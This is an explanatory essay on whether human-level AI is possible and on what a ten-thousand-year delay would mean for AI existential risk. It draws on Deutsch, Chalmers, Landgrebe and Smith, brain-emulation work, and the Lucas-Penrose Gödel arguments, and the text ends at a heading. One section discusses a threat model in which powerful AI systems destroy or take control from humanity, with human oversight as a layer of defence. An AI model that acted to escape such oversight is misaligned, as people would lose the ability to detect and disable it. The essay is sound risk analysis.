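# Whether strong AI is impossible, and what a ten-thousand-year delay would change

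## What "strong AI", "impossible" and "delay" mean

Strong AI is a common name for artificial intelligence that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, unlike programs that do one job well. Some researchers and philosophers think that such machines, or more capable ones that might follow them, could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. People who reject this worry often answer that nobody can ever build strong AI, or that it is too far off to matter.

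People sometimes give both answers at once. In October 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, quoted a claim from a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". The quotation combines a claim about when such robots might arrive with a claim about whether they ever could.

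If strong AI is impossible, it will never pose a risk, and there is nothing to prepare for. A delay would leave the risk in place, so anyone who wants to ignore it needs a further reason. That reason might be that the stakes shrink with distance, that nobody alive has an interest in what happens so late, or that nothing people do today could make a difference by then. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

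Russell also answers impossibility and distance separately. He points out that the AI100 report gives no argument for impossibility, and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He then responds to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. This is a good reply to someone who thinks strong AI is fifty years away, but it is much less clear that it works for ten thousand years. The point about atoms doesn't help with that question, because it is about whether strong AI is possible, not when it will arrive.

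Both answers still have defenders. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that strong AI is impossible in his book *Turing's Mistake*, though its publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced it in 2026 under a more cautious headline, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to AI risk, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) list a frequent argument that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away, so working on their safety now is a waste. They list impossibility as a separate objection, and think both are mistaken.

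### Two meanings of "strong AI"

"Strong AI" originally meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle (1980) used the term this way in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Neither term refers to how much a machine can do. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, and Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. So a person can consistently believe both that strong AI in Searle's sense is impossible and that machines will one day outdo people at every kind of intellectual work.

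The risk depends on what machines can do, so "strong AI" here means human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Many people call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

Superintelligence goes beyond human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. Human-level AI might lead quickly to superintelligence, or there might be a ceiling on AI somewhere near the human level. An argument for such a ceiling is an argument against superintelligence, but not against human-level AI.

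### What computers can compute

Several of the arguments for impossibility draw on the theory of computation. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a clerk could follow without knowing their purpose. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this notion precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what to write, which way to move and when to stop. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the right output on the tape, however much time and tape that takes. Turing also described a universal machine, which can read the rule table of any other machine off its tape and imitate it. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. Most mathematicians accept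 the Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever any algorithm can.

### Four grades of "impossible"

"Impossible" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them may be useless as an argument for another.

Some things are impossible because they are contradictory. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would run forever. If D were run on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the original program cannot exist. To prove AI impossible in this sense, one would have to show that the description of the machine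 contradicts itself. The technology writer Kevin Kelly attempts something like this, in a passage that Russell quotes, when he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

Other things involve no contradiction but violate physical law. A story about a spacecraft that overtakes a beam of light can be consistent, but relativity rules out such a spacecraft. Russell's question about arrangements of atoms concerns this kind of impossibility. When people call strong AI "impossible in principle", they should mean that logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, however much time and money is available.

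A task can also be permanently infeasible, meaning that physical law allows it but it takes knowledge or resources that nobody will ever have. An example is a complete table of the best move in every position of the board game Go. The table is computable, and no law forbids any single step of working it out, but a full-sized board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms, so there is nothing to write it on. Such a result can prove little about what machines can do, since Go programs beat the best human players without the table, and doing so doesn't require perfect play.

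In the weakest sense, something is "impossible" if people could build it but never do. Biologists have cloned sheep and monkeys. No known law of nature or lack of resources stops them from cloning a person, but no one is confirmed to have done it.

If strong AI involves a contradiction or violates a law of physics, no one can ever build it. The same is true if it is permanently infeasible, but showing that requires a limit on what any future builder could obtain, and the shortcomings of present methods or budgets do not establish one. The claim that people could build strong AI but never will is a forecast about human conduct, and it must hold every year.

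A proof that strong AI is impossible applies to a particular kind of system, such as programs running on digital computers or language models that learn from text. Even a sound proof may not rule out strong AI in a different kind of machine.

### The argument for the risk, and two ways its first premise can fail

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for the risk to two premises:

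1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. The first premise is about whether AI gains that capacity, and the second is about what happens once it does. Neither premise involves superintelligence. They describe a future in which millions of merely human-level systems run large parts of the economy and the weapons, and competition between these systems and humans ends in destruction.

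"Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. This definition is close to that of existential risk, which usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

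Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first is false if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity (a technical plateau), or if humanity bans such AI and the ban holds (a cultural plateau). The second is false if the powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, which Cappelen and colleagues call alignment, or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do aim to destroy it, which they call oversight.

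They then treat the four as layers of protection and multiply. Write *t* for the chance of a technical plateau, *c* for the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, and *a* and *o* for the chances that alignment and then oversight succeed if everything before them has failed. The chance of destruction is

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

With every layer at one half, that comes to 6.25 percent, though the numbers are only illustrative. If dangerous AI is certainly impossible, *t* is 1 and the product is zero, whatever anyone thinks about bans or alignment. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a technical plateau and leaves the other three layers at one half gets 1.25 percent. That is much lower, but still too high to ignore when the outcome is the end of humanity. An argument for impossibility therefore has to be close to conclusive before it can dismiss the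 risk by itself.

The philosopher Leonard Dung has objected that humanity might survive in a way not on the list, in which case the product overstates the danger. In published replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that the method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high.

The plateaus nearly match the four grades of impossibility. The first three grades are all ways of getting a technical plateau, provided that the impossible thing is *dangerous* AI. Cappelen and colleagues interpret a technical plateau strictly, so that it rules out both systems that terrorists could use to destroy humanity and systems that turn on people unprompted. They add in the replies that if relatively weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, that would not be a technical plateau either. So a world could lack a technical plateau even if human-level AI were impossible.

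A cultural plateau is only one reason a possible machine might not be built. Research might also dwindle for lack of money or because the field's norms discourage it, and Cappelen and colleagues leave the reader to decide which kind of plateau that would be. A ban would have to last for thousands of years to have the effect they require.

### Ten thousand years

That timescale is unusual, since most of the debate is about decades. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives AI over a few thousand years, and this longer period weakens some familiar objections. Sceptics argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text for training. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these points may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia.

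Ten thousand years is longer still, and a delay of that length does not fit neatly into their scheme. Suppose researchers fail to build dangerous AI for ten thousand years and then succeed. To anyone who looks only a few thousand years ahead, this will look like a technical plateau, because the first premise is false for that whole period. But a true technical plateau requires that researchers never work out how to build such systems, and here they do, so the danger comes after the period considered.

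A delay means that human-level AI is possible and that people do eventually build it, but that the first one appears ten thousand years from now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer those who put superintelligence centuries away by pointing out that it could come sooner. This is a fair reply to a forecast, because someone whose best guess is ten thousand years, but who sees even a 1 percent chance of it arriving this century, has a near-term risk to think about. Here the date is stipulated, so there is no chance of an earlier arrival, and any reason for concern has to come from the distant event itself.

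The ten-thousand-year delay is a test of the arguments. It would be a very strange forecast, given what AI systems can do in December 2026. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in short text conversations people often mistake them for humans. But they can also do expert work on one task and then fail at another that a competent person would find routine, and nobody knows how long they will keep falling short.

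## The case that human-level AI is possible in principle

The simplest argument that human-level AI is possible starts from human brains, which already do everything the machine would have to do.

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. Human brains do all the intellectual work that humans do.
3. So physical systems can do that work.
4. If nature can produce such systems, no law of physics stops people from producing them.
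5. So no law of physics rules out human-level AI.

Whatever exists is free of contradiction and obeys the laws of physics, so anyone who grants that brains are physical has to accept the first three steps. The step from something that grew to something people make is easier to doubt. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. But a lucky accident is still physically possible, and engineers can study the brains it produced.

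Someone could also argue that a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical controls behaviour in a way no machine could copy. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who doubts that strong AI is possible, describes a version of the argument that avoids this dispute in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*. As far as anyone knows, the physical world is finite and discrete, so whatever minds consist of, a finite string of symbols could describe everything a person observably does, and some program could print that string. Holloway points out that the program might just contain the whole string, like a video recording, and nobody would call a recording intelligent. He's right. A recording can't answer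 a question that nobody asked the person, so this version doesn't show that human-level AI is possible.

The argument from the brain is also limited, because a thinking organ grown from living cells in a laboratory would satisfy it without any computer. Showing that a programmed computer could do the same work requires a link between physics and computation.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch argument

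In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed the principle that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. These systems include any object people could experiment on.

Under Deutsch's definitions, a computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable from outside. This means that if someone prepares both in matching ways and runs the same experiment on each, any given result is as likely for the computer as for the system. A computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

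Turing machines don't meet this standard in classical physics. A swinging pendulum can be in a continuum of positions, which outnumber the finite inputs a Turing machine can take, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, given what physicists know about the forces in nature, it can perfectly simulate every real finite system. This computer is faster than a Turing machine at some tasks, but it can only compute functions that a Turing machine can also compute. An ordinary computer could therefore approximate the same simulations, though perhaps extremely slowly.

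Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reconstruct the resulting argument for AI in order to attack it:

1. The human brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate that change to any precision.
4. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

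In quantum mechanics, the change in step 2 has a standard formula. For a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, the state after time *t* is the starting state multiplied by the operator

*U*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and *H*, the Hamiltonian, is the mathematical expression for the system's energy. Anyone who knows *H* and the starting state can in principle work out the rest.

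In a later essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch writes that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because computation is universal, and that the field has made no progress towards it in sixty years. He gives a reason for the second claim in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Programmers improved chess engines by increasingly confining the search to moves that serve a fixed goal, whereas a general intelligence would need to be able to choose its own goals, and might decide in the middle of a game that it would rather not win. If Deutsch is right, universality guarantees that a suitable program exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

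### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith first point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that modern physics provides good models only for artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch has sometimes claimed more for the principle, as in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, where he says universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. His 1985 paper is more careful, showing that quantum theory is compatible with the principle and giving the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either, but physicists would drop either one if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

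So Landgrebe and Smith are right about the principle's status, but their objection does little to show that AI is impossible. The principle would have to fail in the brain, in a way that matters to thinking, and even then only AI that runs on computers would be ruled out. Deutsch notes that if some physical system depended on a function no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute it. Chalmers makes a similar reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that brains rely on quantum processes no algorithm can capture: engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. The argument from the brain would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the machine being a computer.

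The objection about data is much stronger. Applying the formula to a human brain would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody has such a model or any way to measure the starting state. The problem is arguably worse than Landgrebe and Smith suggest, because under quantum mechanics no measurement can reveal the complete unknown state of a single system.

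But this is an objection to carrying out the simulation, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that. They are strict materialists, and they write that simulability in principle is compatible with their thesis. They claim that no one could ever obtain a model of the brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Although they describe human-level AI as mathematically impossible, their reply to Deutsch defends only the claim that it is permanently infeasible.

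The objection also assumes that the simulation has to follow every particle. That would be necessary to predict exactly what one brain will do next, but not to build human-level AI. No two people's brains match particle for particle, and heat constantly jostles the particles in each, yet people go on thinking. Whatever makes them intelligent has to survive those differences. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly a thousand trillion particles for each one. A model that described each neuron with a few dozen numbers would ignore nearly all of that detail.

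Landgrebe and Smith would answer that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, and they point to what intoxication and neurological disease do to people. These examples show that the brain's chemistry matters, so a model that left it out might well fail, but they don't show that every particle matters. Experiments will have to settle how much detail a model needs.

Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. It would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic process, so it would have the same forecasting problem that they think defeats machine learning. But a human brain doesn't predict an open environment either. They say themselves that it responds adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. An exact copy with working senses and limbs would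 respond in the same way, so being unable to forecast the world wouldn't make it less intelligent than the person it copies.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers wants to show that human-level AI will actually arrive, which is a stronger conclusion than Deutsch's. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and by "emulation" a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues as follows:

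1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

A machine here means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the parts of a heart or a kidney do. Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, so the claim that an emulation would be AI is nearly true by definition. Searle's objection that a program might behave perfectly and understand nothing therefore doesn't affect the conclusion. Chalmers adds that a system that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

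Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this timescale to be cautious, because enthusiasts at the time were predicting decades or less. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, but Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry. If emulation needs more resources than anyone can gather, the shortage could count as either.

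The most doubtful claim is that people will gain the capacity to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith's point about data applies fully here, because emulating a brain requires measurements of it as well as a computer. Chalmers also cites science's record of understanding biological machines better and better, with no limit in sight. That record is good evidence that the work will continue, but weaker evidence for when it will succeed. If emulation took ten thousand years, Chalmers would be wrong about "before long", but the same argument without a date would still hold.

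### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of emulation than Chalmers does. An emulation has to produce a brain's outputs by the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned to imitate a person's writing from their diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

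Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring and a model built from both. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough precision to detect individual signals. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and they miss much of the fast activity.

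Wiring is easier to study, because researchers can preserve a dead brain, slice it and photograph it for as long as they need. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But the largest dense map of mouse brain in the 2025 report covers only a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

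Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games, which prompted the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) to write in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong or fast each connection is, or the electrical properties of each cell.

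Mineault, however, describes a crude 2024 model of the fly brain that still produced simple behaviours. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and scaled every connection by one constant, which they found by trial and error. This is modest evidence that a model can reproduce some of what a brain does while leaving out nearly all its physical detail.

However, lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain (The Transmitter, *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*), although its own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result a work in progress. Two weeks later Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues posted a response, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly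 body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting creature walked much like a fly, but Brunton and colleagues call it biologically meaningless.

That is a warning for neuroscientists, but the fact that the sphinx walked without the right biology is rather encouraging for someone who wants human-level AI, since AI in the capability sense only has to perform the tasks.

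In more careful work on the fly, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a model at a conference in November 2026 that links the wiring map to a digital body. Xu Yue (2026), in *Scientists Use Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fly's Movements*, a report for China Science Daily, describes how the researchers matched each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as it does in living flies. The digital fly also turned when they activated those neurons while it was walking forward.

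For mammals, the computing needed to simulate a brain is further along than the data. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation divides each neuron into many compartments, and Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the simulation can't copy any particular mouse's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simpler models of an entire mouse brain need about 10^14 operations a second, which a single modern chip can perform, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds.

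Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical limits will keep researchers from recording every neuron in a large brain for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how wiring and chemistry determine neural activity, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. No one knows whether this will work. If it does, researchers would not need to record the starting state of a human brain, a measurement that Landgrebe and Smith consider hopeless.

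### The argument from actuality

If human-level AI already existed, that alone would show it is possible. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does exist. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they take general intelligence to mean competence across many domains, with real depth in each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual human has, or a human-like design, since the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. People infer one another's intelligence from what they do, and Chen and colleagues judge machines the same way, using a series of increasingly demanding tests.

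The first level is ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second level is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think the best models pass both. They put revolutionary scientific discoveries at a third, higher level but don't require them, because few humans ever make any. They answer the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories, and the objection that models lack bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

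Critics have attacked the evidence as well as the definition. Landgrebe and Smith cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the answers in training. But some of the flawed tests had rejected correct solutions, so some of the errors lowered the models' scores. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent.

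Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar outputs can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, language models often reached the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources, but stayed confident in cases where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. This matters even to someone who cares only about capability, because a system that gets familiar cases right by the wrong process may fail on unfamiliar ones. Their reply also played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques on fairly obscure problems, but AI systems have since solved far more famous ones.

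Their best argument is that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening the term. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the comment, likewise criticizes a slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because Chen and colleagues compare models with an individual person, and no individual can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do. A machine could therefore be as generally intelligent as any one of us and still fall short of human-level AI. Present systems do fall short, since they fail at some routine tasks.

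The argument from actuality therefore doesn't prove that human-level AI is possible, but it weakens some arguments that it is impossible. Machines can now hold a convincing conversation and solve some hard new problems in mathematics, so any proof that no machine could do these things must be wrong. Anyone who still thinks that human-level AI is impossible has to find the barrier in work that machines can't yet do.

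## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outrun machines

Mathematical logic offers one candidate for such a barrier. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of exact rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people can recognise the truths that a machine following such rules cannot prove, and that human mathematicians therefore do something no computer could do.

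### The first incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated exactly enough for a computer to check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

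Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any consistent formal system F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. It states that there is a true sentence of arithmetic that F can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct one:

1. Give every symbol, formula and proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers.
2. A computer can check whether one number encodes a proof in F of the formula that another number encodes. Arithmetic can express anything that a computer can check in this way, so some formula of arithmetic means "F cannot prove formula number *x*".
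3. Some formulas have a blank where a number should go. To diagonalise such a formula is to fill the blank with the formula's own code number.
4. Take the formula "F cannot prove the result of diagonalising formula number ___", find its code number, and diagonalise it. Call the resulting sentence G.

G means that F can't prove the result of diagonalising that formula. That result is G itself, so G is true exactly when F can't prove it. The trick resembles the one in Turing's halting proof, where the program D runs on its own text.

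Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and F could prove that this number encodes a proof of G. F would then prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Adding G to F as an axiom gives a larger system with its own unprovable sentence.

This argument depends on F being consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, so F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

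Gödel's theorems apply to computers because formal systems and programs that print theorems are interchangeable. For any program that prints statements of arithmetic, some formal system proves those statements and whatever follows from them.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem shows minds are not machines:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
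2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950. He pointed out that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer hasn't beaten all machines at once, since another machine could answer it. Lucas replies that he only has to beat whichever machine his opponent proposes as a model of the mind. If the opponent adds that machine's Gödel sentence to it, or even a rule for adding an endless series of such sentences, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence.

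According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But human-level AI only has to do nearly all of people's intellectual work, and Lucas's argument allows for that. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. He also accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might answer Gödel questions correctly, though he would then call it a mind rather than a machine, which would not change any danger it posed.

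### Whether we can know that our reasoning is consistent

Most critics attack the claim that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that, in general, a person can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove that too. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that its system is consistent.

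Lucas argues that a machine that models us is consistent if we are, and that we can reasonably say we are. People do contradict themselves, but he regards this as a malfunction, because they take back one of the two statements when they notice. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, whereas there are some that people refuse to assert. He adds that thought is possible only if we assume our own consistency. Gödel ruled out only a proof of consistency from inside the system, so Lucas sees nothing wrong with an informal argument from outside it.

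The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*, replies that Lucas confuses two statements. The first is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent. The second is a hugely complicated statement about numbers, obtained by applying Gödel's theorem to a program that reproduces those methods. A person could be sure of the first and have no idea whether the second is true. Putnam imagines that the program for an idealised mathematician's brain fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We might read every line and still be unable to tell whether the program outputs only correct proofs.

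This seems decisive against Lucas. Modern language models make the possibility easy to picture. Each consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read those numbers and work out everything the model would assert.

The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much Lucas has to assume. Suppose someone adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. A mind that could judge the consistency of every formal system could also settle every claim that all whole numbers pass some mechanical test. No computer can do that, so anyone who grants people this ability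 has already assumed that they surpass computers.

Lucas also considers fallible machines, which accept unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they lead to contradictions. He thinks Gödel's theorem applies to these machines too, because they still follow rules. Putnam disagrees, and he is right about the mathematics. The theorem applies to programs whose outputs are final. If a program can retract its outputs, there need not be a machine that can list exactly the statements it ends up keeping. A program that simulated mathematicians would have to retract some of its outputs, since mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved.

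Penrose is interested in what mathematicians could perceive in principle, once they have corrected their errors. Putnam replies that this changes the subject, because what an ideal mathematician would accept concerns the standards of good mathematics, not what any brain does. An AI system only has to match real mathematicians.

### Penrose's arguments

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a more careful version of Lucas's argument. Penrose calls a program sound if it proves only truths, and he concludes that no program we could know to be sound captures all of our mathematical ability. Chalmers and Putnam accept this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that we run on a sound program we can't recognise as sound.

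Penrose finds that hard to believe. He thinks that if our reasoning came down to axioms and rules, we could see that each of them was valid. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain needn't look anything like a list of axioms. It might take in a statement, run through an enormous computation and output "yes" or "no". Logicians could construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself.

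Replying to his critics in *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) adds that natural selection is unlikely to have produced such a sophisticated algorithm, since our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. He thinks it favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity could also be computational. Developers now train programs to do research mathematics using text and practice problems, without writing an algorithm for advanced mathematics. The comparison with evolution is imperfect because the training material includes a lot of mathematics.

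Penrose also has a newer argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". On the supposition, that assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
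4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains all my methods plus that supposition. So F′ should be able to prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He blames the contradiction on the assumption that we know our methods are sound, and he supports this by deriving a similar contradiction without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. His reasoner can do arithmetic, is aware of its own beliefs and inferences, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. By diagonalising, it can construct a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner doesn't believe it. It can work out that believing this sentence would make its beliefs inconsistent. Since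 it is certain that they are consistent, it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence. But that implies the sentence is true, so the reasoner believes it after all. Chalmers concludes that our methods may be sound, but we can't know this with the certainty that Penrose needs.

Penrose replies that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it only makes assertions of a limited kind, and he restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's troublesome sentence is about beliefs, so this restriction excludes it. Penrose compares the restriction to how mathematicians discuss sets of sets but avoid the set of all sets, which leads to paradox.

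Logicians have since spent three decades trying to write the argument out in full, but nobody has turned it into an accepted proof. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) sets up a formal theory of truth and provability that can express the argument, and proves that the argument is invalid in that theory. Johannes Stern reports in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version. He did find a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because the theory has what he calls a pathological feature. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* interprets the two steps that Koellner rejects as being only about arithmetic and defends them on that reading, but doesn't find the argument fully conclusive.

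### Gödel's disjunction

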